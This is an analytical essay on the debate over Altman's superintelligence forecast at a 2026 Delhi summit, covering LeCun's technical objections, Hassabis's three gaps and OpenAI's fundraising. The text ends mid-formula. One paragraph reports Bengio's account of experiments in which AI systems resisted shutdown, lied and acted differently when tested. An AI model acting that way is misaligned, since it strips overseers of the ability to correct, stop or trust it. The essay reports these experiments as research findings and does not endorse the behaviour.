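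As evidence, Nilekani said that it had taken nine months to work out how to run an AI service for farmers safely at scale in the state of Maharashtra, three months to do the same in Ethiopia, and three weeks to adapt it for livestock with the Indian dairy cooperative Amul. The last figure may be a little low. According to Digital Watch's summary of the leaders' meeting, he said that the idea for the Amul service came on 8 January and that it launched on 11 February, nearly five weeks later. That is still much faster than nine months, but all three projects were in agriculture and built on one another, and a hospital or a court might not be able to reuse many of the lessons from them.

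Amodei also had some evidence of quick adoption. Use of Claude and of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had doubled in India in four months. This is compatible with the frictions he described, because programmers can start using a new tool immediately, while a bank has to change its procedures first. At the leaders' meeting he encouraged other AI companies to publish figures on how people use their models, as Anthropic does, so that governments could follow the economic effects as they happened. Such figures would help to settle how fast AI is spreading, but would be much less useful for judging how near superintelligence is.

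Nilekani warned of a backlash if useful applications came too slowly and all the public saw of AI was deepfakes and higher electricity bills. He compared white-collar workers' resentment of AI with blue-collar workers' earlier resentment of globalisation. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, said that AI was accelerating faster than "our institutions, our governance frameworks, and even our intuition". He and Amodei may both be right, since companies can take years to reorganise around AI and regulators can take even longer to adapt.

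### Who was answering whom

None of these speeches was a reply to Altman. The Core wrote that Sikka "reinforced" the shift in productivity and that Amodei "added a complementary perspective", which suggests a joint discussion, but Altman, Sikka and Amodei appeared separately. Sikka mentioned Hassabis and the industrialist Mukesh Ambani by name, but not Altman. Amodei was answering a question about his own earlier statements.

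It is unclear which speakers had heard the others. Digital Watch lists Sikka's speech at noon and Hassabis's at 1:30 p.m., but in the transcripts the host thanks Hassabis before introducing Sikka, and thanks Sikka before introducing Amodei and Nilekani. The listed times are therefore unreliable and do not establish whether Altman spoke before or after any of them.

Setting the speakers side by side can also change how confident they seem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East kept the "maybe" in Hassabis's prediction but cut "If we are right" from the start of Altman's data-centre claim. A reader comparing the two would think Altman was more certain than he was.

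Altman made the clearest reference by one laboratory head to another when he told the leaders' meeting that AI would be "maybe, as Demis said, ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution", and ten times faster. He did not repeat his own date for superintelligence, and he said that "no one knows exactly what's going to happen". Amodei, Hassabis, Wang, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral had all spoken before him in that session. None of them mentioned Altman's forecast or gave a date for AGI or superintelligence. This doesn't show that they agreed with him, because a short speech in front of a prime minister is a poor occasion for contradicting a competitor.

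One of Amodei's predictions, about economic growth, did get a direct reply. He told Matthan he had wondered whether AI could bring 10% annual growth to developed countries, and whether India, with its technical talent and so much catching up to do, could reach 20 or 25%. He admitted that this "sounds absurd". An economy that grows by 25% a year doubles in about three years, which is hard to reconcile with the slow adoption he had described a few minutes earlier. When Matthan asked Nilekani what governments should do to achieve such growth, Nilekani said, "I don't know about 25 and all that," and added that he would be happy with 10.

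## Researchers' technical objections and the replies

Yann LeCun gave the bluntest rejection of a two-year timeline at the summit. Formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, he is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a start-up building an alternative to LLMs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method behind LLMs and most other modern AI. LeCun expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, perhaps after his death, but thought that companies building ever larger LLMs were taking the wrong approach.

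### Whether LeCun was answering Altman

LeCun and Altman both spoke on 19 February. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) places LeCun's remarks "shortly after" Altman's, which makes them sound like a reply. Digital Watch lists the opposite order, with LeCun from noon to 12:30 and Altman from 12:45. Neither source is firm evidence of the order, since Digital Watch's listed times are unreliable.

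Maria Shakil, managing editor of India Today, interviewed LeCun on stage and began by asking whether we are on a path to "the smartest mind that humanity has ever known", and whether it would come in our lifetime. She didn't mention Altman, OpenAI or a date. LeCun replied, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported only the second half of that answer and described the question as being about the near term, which made him seem more dismissive than he was. Shakil put much the same question to Amanda Brock, chief executive of the open-source body OpenUK, according to a transcript on Dailymotion.

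LeCun brought up the figure of two years himself, when Shakil asked whether people were overestimating or underestimating the change. He said researchers had been wrongly predicting human-level AI for 60 or 70 years, and that "super intelligent systems within two years" were "just not happening". The figure is close to Altman's "couple of years", so LeCun may have had the keynote in mind, but Amodei had given a similar timeline at Davos in January. LeCun's argument was also older than either forecast. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes him telling AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI.

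LeCun also made his case when he closed the summit's research symposium, according to an unsigned summary of the event. Hassabis had opened the symposium, and the press had reported his remarks by 18 February, so LeCun probably spoke at least a day before Altman's keynote. He was rejecting short timelines in general, and Altman's was one of them.

LeCun was vaguer about his own timeline. He told Shakil that we were "still very far" from human-level AI, then that "we're not very far", and then "we're seeing the end of the tunnel". In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he hoped to know in six or seven years whether researchers were on a good path to animal-level intelligence and, with luck, to see human-level intelligence "within the decade". By April 2026 he was saying that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human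 intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

If LeCun meant ten years by "within the decade", his best-case estimate was about 2034, which is also the latest date Hassabis gave in Delhi for AGI. The two men may disagree more about how to build such a system than about when it will arrive.

### Why he thinks predicting text falls short

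On 21 February, LeCun spoke at the Synapse conclave in Gurugram, near Delhi, in a session the organisers called *LLMs are dumb. Superintelligence won’t arrive by scaling them up* (2026). "We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs," he said, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). His lecture slides explain his reasoning in more detail than either conversation.

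LeCun's objection starts with how LLMs learn. Developers give the model a stretch of text and adjust it until it assigns a high probability to the word that comes next (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). This works because a language has a limited number of words, so the model can give each of them a probability. No such list exists for the next frame of a video, and most of the details are unpredictable, such as how every leaf on a tree will move in the next second. A model that has to predict every pixel tends to average the possibilities and produce a blur. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he thinks video generators get round this by inventing plausible details. He concludes that the method that worked for text can't teach a machine how the physical world behaves.

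He also thinks text contains too little of what people know. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for his lecture at Brown, estimates that an LLM typically trains on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which two million optic nerve fibres have each carried about one byte a second:

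16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

On these figures, the child has taken in slightly more data through the eyes alone than the LLM has from all its text. (ThePrint gave the amount of text as "a few trillion TBs", but LeCun's figure comes to about 90 terabytes.)

LeCun thinks this explains why AI can pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads, but no robot can clear a dinner table as well as a ten-year-old, and no AI can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, which computer scientists call Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

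LeCun's next objection is about planning. In his view, agents based on LLMs go straight from a situation to an action, without first predicting where several possible actions would lead and choosing the best. "Agentic systems cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions," he said, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). In the Shaastra interview he added that an LLM produces its output in a fixed number of computational steps, while reasoning takes as many as the problem requires. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and replies before it chooses.

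LeCun also has a mathematical argument that long answers go wrong. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) used *e* for the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. LeCun wrote that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote in the month of the summit, which says that compounding errors make long tasks brittle.

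### What a world model would add

LeCun, speaking at Brown, defined a world model as one that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A system with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of different actions before taking any. It would turn what it perceives into a compact description, propose a sequence of actions and predict the outcome. It would then score that outcome against its task and safety limits, which LeCun calls guardrails, and search for a better sequence. Because it works out its actions afresh each time, it could in principle handle a task it had never practised.

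LeCun proposes to avoid the pixel problem with the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which converts both the present scene and the future one into abstract representations and predicts the second from the first. For a falling cup, it might keep the cup's position and speed but ignore the changing light on the wall behind. The system could learn to represent every scene identically, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to train the system to keep as much information as possible in its representations while reducing its prediction errors.

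Long plans need several levels of prediction. LeCun's example is a trip to Paris from his office at New York University. The top level of the plan is to get to the airport, the next is to take a taxi, and the lowest is to go down to the street. Predictions at the higher levels cover more time in less detail.

The results so far are modest. LeCun says he and his colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on a million hours of video and then used it to plan a robot's actions. French Tech Journal reports that V-JEPA models can also flag physically impossible events in a video. That is some evidence of physical common sense, but far less than a robot would need to clear a dinner table.

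World models may not be enough either. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes a researcher who points out that people took tens of thousands of years to get from what they saw to Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, by building up concepts and mathematics. He had seen nothing like this in current deep learning systems. LeCun's approach, JEPA, is also deep learning, so the doubt applies to it as well as to LLMs.

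### AI as an amplifier

LeCun told Shakil that "an amplifier for human intelligence" was more interesting than a machine that surpasses people at everything. He compared LLMs to the printing press, libraries and search engines, which all made knowledge easier to access. He said everyone would eventually manage a staff of intelligent machines, much as professors and politicians already manage people smarter than themselves.

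He expected the economic effect to be gradual. He cited economists who estimate that AI will add about 0.6% a year to productivity, or roughly 6% after ten years, and he did not expect an identifiable point at which the economy takes off. The next day, Altman told his Express Adda audience that he expected a faster takeoff than he once had.

LeCun's picture of a staff of machines cleverer than their managers is similar to what Altman calls superintelligence. It is more reassuring mainly because he assumes people will stay in charge. He said at Synapse that people want to dominate because they are social animals, and that machines would want to dominate only if engineers built that desire into them.

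LeCun also denied that human-level AI would arrive on a particular day. Machines already beat people at a growing number of narrow tasks, he said, and no test could show when they had become more intelligent overall. This is a good objection to Altman's forecast, but it also makes LeCun's own claim about the next two years harder to check.

### How well the objections hold up

Some of LeCun's claims are about how LLMs work, and others are about what they will fail to do. Success at mathematics does little to settle the claims about how they work, because a model can prove a theorem without being able to predict what happens to a dropped cup. LeCun had already allowed for such success, telling Shakil that in coding and perhaps some mathematics, LLMs seemed to do more than retrieve information, though he said these were still largely matters of manipulating symbols. Two days later at Synapse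 he was harsher, saying that LLMs "cannot develop" intuition or any real human intelligence skills.

The error formula is the weakest of LeCun's arguments. It assumes that every token carries the same risk of error and that a model can never recover from a mistake. But a model can reread its answer, run the code it has written or start again, and AI agents have since completed much longer tasks than the formula would suggest. Errors could also accumulate in LeCun's own system, which feeds each prediction into the next. He relies on the higher levels of planning to limit these errors.

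LeCun's point about fixed computation is also weaker than it was. An LLM does a roughly fixed amount of work per token, but reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can write more of them for a harder problem. They can also describe several plans, predict the likely result of each and pick one, which is a crude form of the search LeCun wants. This may still fail where the consequences are physical and hard to put into words, so his case for world models is stronger in robotics than in office work.

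The arithmetic in the data comparison is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much can be learned from data. What a child sees each second mostly repeats the second before, while a page of a physics textbook summarizes centuries of work. Children who are born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still grow up intelligent. The leading models also train on images and sound, so an argument about text alone no longer fully applies to them.

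LeCun overstated his case when he told Shakil that "we don't even have self-driving cars", since driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities. In his slides he asks more carefully for a "Level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions. Learning to drive in 20 hours is still a fair challenge, but it has little to do with the forecast. Altman's examples of superintelligence were running a major company and doing scientific research, and a system could do much of either without being able to load a dishwasher. The objection about planning is more relevant to those examples, because a chief executive has to foresee how staff, customers and rivals will react over several years.

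The usual reply to LeCun is that a machine needn't think like a person to outperform one, and he accepts this. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by computer standards, and that systems with well-defined objectives "can surpass human performance without imitation", for instance by playing against themselves. An LLM-based system might therefore outdo the best mathematicians and still understand the physical world less well than a cat. The reply is weaker for running a company, because nobody can repeat a merger many times to find out which decision was best.

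The paper is also milder than LeCun's speeches. It proposes that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", AI that can learn to do any human task better than people can, as well as useful tasks that people can't do. It favours world models but does not prescribe a single design. At Brown, LeCun called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS", and in his slides he tells anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs.

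LLMs might also help to find whatever is missing. Amodei based his short timeline at Davos on recursive self-improvement of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). If LLM-based agents invented a good world model in 2027, LeCun would have been right that LLMs alone were not enough, but Altman could still be right about the date. Altman spoke of a "trajectory" and never said that an early superintelligence would be an LLM. LeCun's objections count against 2028 only if the missing parts take years to find, and his main evidence for that is how often AI has proved harder than researchers expected. That history is a good reason for caution, but earlier researchers did not have AI systems to help them.

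### The abilities Hassabis found missing

Hassabis also thought that current systems lacked something important, but he didn't conclude that LLMs were a dead end. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* reports that he named three gaps. The first is continual learning, since developers train a model and then freeze it, while people go on learning from experience. The second is long-term planning. According to The Tribune (2026), he said that systems could plan over the short term but couldn't plan over years the way people do. The third is consistency, which he called "probably one of the biggest issues", complaining of the systems' "jaggedness".

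All three gaps would matter a great deal in a chief executive, who has to learn on the job, plan beyond the next few weeks and avoid even occasional absurd mistakes. Developers can partly make up for a model's inability to learn after training by giving it written notes or releasing new versions often, but notes are a poor substitute for experience. The gaps matter less in mathematics, where a system can fail many times as long as someone can recognise the one proof that works. Hassabis's list is therefore a better argument against the business half of Altman's definition than against the research half.

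Hassabis wanted to build on existing models. Business Today reported that his route to AGI combined the broad knowledge of foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs) with planning and reasoning from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. LeCun agrees that machines need to plan better, but he would mostly start again. In his slides, he recommends using reinforcement learning only when planning fails to produce the predicted outcome.

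The gaps are a reason to expect a longer timeline, because closing each one requires new research as well as more compute, but they don't show how much longer. At Davos in January, Hassabis put the chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade at 50%, according to Digital Watch, while Fortune (2026) reported his estimate as "five to 10 years". He also said at Davos that coding and mathematics were advancing quickly but that the natural sciences were harder. A single breakthrough in continual learning could bring his date forward by years, but nobody can predict when one will happen.

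Hassabis and LeCun had also argued publicly in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. Hassabis said that brains were "extremely general" because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The dispute matters to how AGI should be defined, but it makes little difference to Altman's forecast, which he explained by naming jobs.

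### Bengio's warning and the 2025 survey

Bengio was more worried than LeCun about where existing methods were leading. According to the unsigned summary, he told the research symposium that advanced AI systems had resisted shutdown, lied to achieve their goals and behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. These were controlled experiments, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But they cast some doubt on LeCun's claim that machines will want power only if engineers design them to. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it achieves that goal.

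Bengio's proposed solution was "Scientist AI", a system that would understand and predict the world without goals of its own, and leave people to decide what to do with its predictions. Like LeCun's world model, it would learn how the world works instead of imitating what people write. LeCun, however, would attach a goal to the model and let it plan, which Bengio wants to avoid.

The summary does not record Bengio giving a date for superintelligence or commenting on Altman's forecast. His evidence supports Altman's request that governments take the possibility seriously, but it has little bearing on the 2028 date. Brock, who runs an industry body and is not an AI researcher, gave a similarly open answer to Shakil's question. She said the products she saw coming to market were "nowhere near it", but that nobody knew "what's going to happen tomorrow".

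The best-known evidence that most researchers agreed with LeCun is a survey from a year before the summit by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society based in the United States. Over three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield presented this as a sign that most academics in the field shared LeCun's view, but did not say how many people responded or how the society chose them.

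The result is now mainly of historical interest, because "current approaches" meant those of early 2025 and developers have changed their methods since then. The statement also concerned only scaling, so Hassabis could have agreed with it and still expected AGI by 2031, as could someone who shared Altman's timeline but expected a new technique to help. And because the statement was about AGI, the result does not show when anyone expected superintelligence.

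Respondents' choice of career may also have affected the result. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge University, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. If so, academics would express more doubt in a survey than OpenAI's staff would, whichever group was right. He still thought short timelines deserved attention, even if Altman and Amodei turned out to be too optimistic. If there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, he said, "we'd put some time into planning for it".

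## The argument that the forecast served OpenAI's fundraising

OpenAI was negotiating its largest funding round to date when Altman spoke in New Delhi, and eight days later it announced $110 billion of new investment. A company that needs so much money benefits if people believe its product will soon outdo the best scientists. Sceptics have long said AI companies' predictions are partly or wholly sales talk.

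### Who made the argument

Few named critics, if any, seem to have made this argument about the February forecast itself. Of the fifteen reports of the keynote, only MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's mentioned the funding round, so most readers had no reason to connect the forecast with it. LeCun complained in Delhi of "overblown expectations" around AGI, according to Capacity, but his argument there was technical.

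Critics who allege a financial motive usually accuse the whole industry. The day after the keynote, the podcast The Last Invention released *The AI Skeptics* (2026), an episode about people who doubt the race to AGI. The presenters call one group "AI Is Grift" because its members regard the race as a con by the technology industry. Their guests included the podcaster Ed Zitron and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University. The episode's description mentions neither Altman nor the summit, and the presenters had probably recorded the interviews before the keynote, so the episode may not have been a response to him.

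Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) wrote about the summit in *Beyond Impact Lingo*, a paper for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argued that phrases such as "AI for Good" and "frugal AI" serve in practice to justify a "machine god" future that harms the environment and excludes most people. They were criticising the vocabulary of the whole event, and Altman's date for superintelligence was a side issue at most.

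The clearest statement of the financial argument came in March 2025, eleven months before the keynote, when Barfield wrote that predictions of imminent AGI helped to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told him that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thought their bosses presented AI as so dangerous that only they could operate it, which would leave everyone else dependent on them. That description doesn't fit the Delhi keynote well, because Altman argued that control by a single company could end in ruin. However, OpenAI would still be selling the access to AI that he wanted everyone to have.

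*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, September 2026) applied the same suspicion to AI bosses' warnings of catastrophe. It concluded that the bosses might be trying to fool the public and that AI might kill everyone anyway. Likewise, Altman could have had a financial reason to give his forecast and still be right.

### The money, in date order

OpenAI was asking investors to bet on very advanced AI before it had any revenue. In an essay for AI Now, Brian Merchant recalls a spring 2019 event where a journalist asked Altman how the company would make money. Altman said he had no idea. He explained that OpenAI had made investors "a soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

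By December 2025 OpenAI had a large business and needed far more capital to expand it. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told the podcast Big Technology he didn't know whether the company would go public the following year, but said "we need lots of capital".

The new round was well advanced before the summit. By 29 January 2026, Amazon was discussing an investment of up to $50 billion in a round that could total $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, meanwhile denied a report that he was unhappy with OpenAI. Ma (2026) wrote on 2 February in *Nvidia CEO denies ‘nonsense’ report he’s unhappy with OpenAI* that OpenAI could receive the largest investment Nvidia had ever made.

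OpenAI (2026) also launched a programme called OpenAI for India with the industrial conglomerate Tata Group on 18 February, the day before the keynote. OpenAI would become the first customer of a data-centre business run by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), taking 100 megawatts of capacity at first and possibly 1 gigawatt later. Tata planned to give its employees ChatGPT Enterprise over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at TCS. OpenAI also promised Indian institutions more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences for education, and said it would open offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru. TCS planned to invest up to $7 billion in data centres, according to Reuters' *India's Tata signs up OpenAI as customer for data centre business* (2026), which called the deal a major boost for the company.

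These deals gave Altman a commercial interest in the data-centre claim in particular. A government that expects most of the world's intellectual capacity to move into data centres will want some of them on its own territory, and OpenAI had just agreed to help fill one. But the companies had announced that agreement before he spoke, so he didn't win it with the speech.

On 20 February, reporters learned that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Ghaffary (2026), *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. The company had previously said it was committed to more than $1.4 trillion of AI infrastructure "in the coming years". The new figure is roughly 43% of the earlier one, but the two may cover different years and different costs, so OpenAI hadn't necessarily cut its plans by more than half. *OpenAI expects compute spend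 of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reported the same number, which a source described as total spending on compute through 2030. Reuters added that OpenAI was preparing for a share listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion.

The lower figure of $600 billion counts slightly against the view that OpenAI was simply building up excitement, because a company that wanted investors to feel superintelligence approaching might have kept the $1.4 trillion figure. But the lower figure would also have reassured anyone who doubted that OpenAI could pay the larger amount, so OpenAI might have lowered it to attract investors.

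On 27 February, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The deal valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. By the time the round closed on 31 March, investors had committed $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, according to OpenAI (2026). Microsoft and many investment firms had joined, and individuals had invested more than $3 billion through their banks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the round as the company's largest by far.

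### OpenAI's revenue and its need for capital

OpenAI's revenue figures are easy to confuse because some cover a full period and others are annualised, meaning that revenue from a recent month or so is scaled up to a year. When a company is growing, its annualised revenue is higher than what it actually earned over the past year.

| Period | Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Revenue for the year | $13 billion | Reuters |
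| 2025, latest rate | Annualised revenue | More than $20 billion | Ghaffary |
| March 2026 | Revenue per month | $2 billion | OpenAI |
| 2030 | Revenue forecast given to investors | More than $280 billion | Ghaffary |

OpenAI's revenue in March was $2 billion a month, an annual rate of $24 billion. OpenAI wrote that its revenue was growing four times as fast as that of the companies that defined the internet and mobile eras, including Alphabet and Meta. Revenue would have to grow by about 85% a year to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $280 billion in 2030.

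On 27 February, the day the $110 billion round was announced, Altman said in a television interview that the money gave OpenAI "a very long runway" but that he expected the company to need more, according to the transcript in CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026). OpenAI therefore still had a motive for optimistic forecasts after the announcement. Whether that motive explains the forecast depends on which of three claims the critics are making, and each needs different evidence. They may mean that Altman said something he didn't believe, that OpenAI attracts people who sincerely expect fast progress, or that the forecast helps to raise money whether or not it is true.

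### Whether Altman believed it

Accusing Altman of insincerity requires knowing what he thought in private. Strong evidence would be an investor document that predicted superintelligence later than he did publicly, or a colleague's testimony that he had told staff something different. No such evidence about this forecast seems to be public.

Altman's earlier statements suggest that he meant the forecast. In September 2025, he told the German newspaper Die Welt that in "another couple of years" AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). He had expressed much the same view, then, five months before the keynote and four months before Bloomberg reported the talks with Amazon. This doesn't prove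 he was sincere, because OpenAI needed money in September 2025 as well. The date implied by "a couple of years" had also moved from late 2027 to early 2028 by the time of the keynote, which fits either a rough belief or a stock line.

Altman has sometimes tried to lower expectations. When rumours spread in January 2025 that OpenAI was close to superintelligence, he told excited followers to cut their expectations "100x", Fortune (2025) reported. Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, complained of "vague AI hype" at about the same time and said that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. A chief executive willing to say anything to excite investors could have let the rumours spread, but a company also has a commercial reason to deny rumours that its next product can't live up to.

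He was also vaguer about dates when investors were watching. He gave the CNBC interview alongside Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. When the presenter, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked how far away AGI was, Altman said he did not "have a timeline to give you", according to CNBC, though he thought progress might be faster than he had expected and called AGI "a near term thing". OpenAI still expected more investors to join the round, so the interview would have been the ideal place to repeat the forecast if it had been mainly a pitch to them.

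Even one of Altman's harshest critics thinks he is sincere. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, which carries a photograph of him at the Delhi summit, accuses him of a "messianic mission" to bring about the singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The writer considers that much worse than salesmanship. Outsiders can't know what Altman believes, but it is telling that his critics have accused him of both fanaticism and insincerity.

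The evidence better supports a milder accusation, that Altman gave only his earlier date in Delhi. He told Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models that could do things people can't. This suggests that he was confident about 2030 and that "a couple of years", the forecast he gave in Delhi, was nearer the early end of his range. He hedged that forecast, but an audience deciding how urgently to prepare would have learned more from hearing both dates.

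### Whether believers choose to work there

Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in 2025 that optimists are more likely to join AI companies. That would make agreement within OpenAI weaker evidence than it looks, even if everyone there is sincere.

Suppose a thousand researchers honestly estimate when superintelligence will arrive, with dates ranging from 2028 to 2060, and a company hires fifty of the hundred who gave the earliest dates. Its employees will all be sincere, and most will agree with one another. When their chief executive says "we believe", as Altman did in the keynote, he will be reporting their views accurately. An outsider would still learn very little from their agreement, because they would agree just as much if the other nine hundred researchers were right.

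Testing this would require recording researchers' timelines before they chose their jobs, then comparing those who joined AI companies with those who turned down offers from them. If people's timelines shortened after they joined, that would point to the influence of colleagues, pay or inside knowledge. Ó hÉigeartaigh offered his idea as a possible explanation and cited no such data.

People who leave AI companies offer some evidence of whether the industry's forecasts are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence", as Samrat X and Sharma recount. He kept that belief after giving up the job, so his salary alone can't explain it. But one resignation is too little to generalise from, and the people most likely to resign publicly are those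 who share the industry's timelines but fear the result.

Selection also affects who runs such a company. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 would be less likely to found a laboratory to build it, or to promise hundreds of billions of dollars for compute by 2030. But people inside the company may also know more than outsiders. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman has said that OpenAI built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. If staff see such systems months before anyone else, their optimism may come partly from what they have seen, as well as from the views they arrived with.

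### Whether the forecast helped to raise the money

A forecast can help a company raise money even if its chief executive believes it and it turns out to be right. The best evidence that Altman's forecast helped OpenAI in this way would be an investor saying it had changed their mind, or better funding terms for OpenAI after the speech.

The timing suggests that the keynote itself had little effect on the amount OpenAI raised. Amazon was discussing its full $50 billion investment three weeks before the speech, and the expected total was already about $100 billion. The total announced on 27 February was $10 billion higher, and OpenAI had added another $12 billion by the end of March. Even if the speech had brought in all of the extra $22 billion, which nobody has suggested, it would account for only 18% of the final $122 billion.

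Altman's predictions over the years may have mattered much more than the Delhi forecast alone. Investors had been hearing since the "soft promise" of 2019 that OpenAI was building something with almost unlimited earning power. This probably had some effect on the company's valuation of $730 billion, given that its revenue in 2025 was $13 billion. The Delhi forecast could have sustained that expectation without persuading any particular investor.

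OpenAI's public case to investors was the more ordinary one that demand exceeded supply. Its February announcement mentioned AGI only as part of the company's mission, and its March announcement discussed users, revenue and compute without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. OpenAI even wrote in March that, as models improve, "the limiting factor shifts from intelligence to usability". The company may have made bolder claims in private presentations.

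The biggest investors also had their own reasons to invest. Amazon and Nvidia sell OpenAI the computing power it buys with their money. In December 2025, when Amazon was discussing a $10 billion investment, Fortune (2025) explained that Amazon would pay OpenAI, OpenAI would pay Amazon's cloud division for compute, and Amazon would record that payment as revenue. Charles Fitzgerald, who writes about cloud computing, told the magazine that it "certainly looks like circular financing". In the final deal, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon's cloud division over eight years and to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Such an investor could profit from OpenAI for years even if superintelligence never arrived.

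On CNBC, Altman replied that the deals would be circular if no new revenue came in from customers, but said revenue was growing extremely fast. Jassy, who didn't mention superintelligence, said OpenAI would not use Trainium unless it was good value, and that he was investing because he believed OpenAI would be one of the "very big winners" in AI.

Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion at first and $35 billion later, and the later payment may have been tied to AGI. In February, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the investment might depend on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching AGI. The technology news site GeekWire then found, in Amazon's filings with the American financial regulator, two events that would oblige Amazon to pay the rest: a share listing and a milestone whose definition the companies had blacked out.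 Bloomberg described the second condition as a technological milestone.

If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI had a $35 billion incentive to say that AGI was near, and later that it had arrived. GeekWire thought Altman had ruled out an AGI milestone when he told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". But Sorkin had asked him whether the new deals contained "AGI term limits" like the one in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, so Altman's answer doesn't rule out a deal that pays out when AGI is reached.

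Amazon's obligation was due to expire on 31 December 2028, the same date as in the data-centre claim, but this is probably a coincidence, since contracts often run to the end of a year. Amazon's decision to hold back 70% of the money is more revealing. An investor sure that superintelligence was two years away would have had less reason to wait for a milestone, although large investors often pay in stages whatever they think of the company.

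Amazon paid the remaining $35 billion by about the end of July 2026. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it paid, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The payment doesn't show that OpenAI had reached the secret milestone, because the contract let Amazon buy the remaining shares whenever it liked.

### What a motive can show

A motive makes testimony less informative, and a little arithmetic shows how much less. The odds that a forecast is true, after someone has made it, are:

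new odds = old odds × P(they say it if it is true) ÷ P(they say it if it is false)

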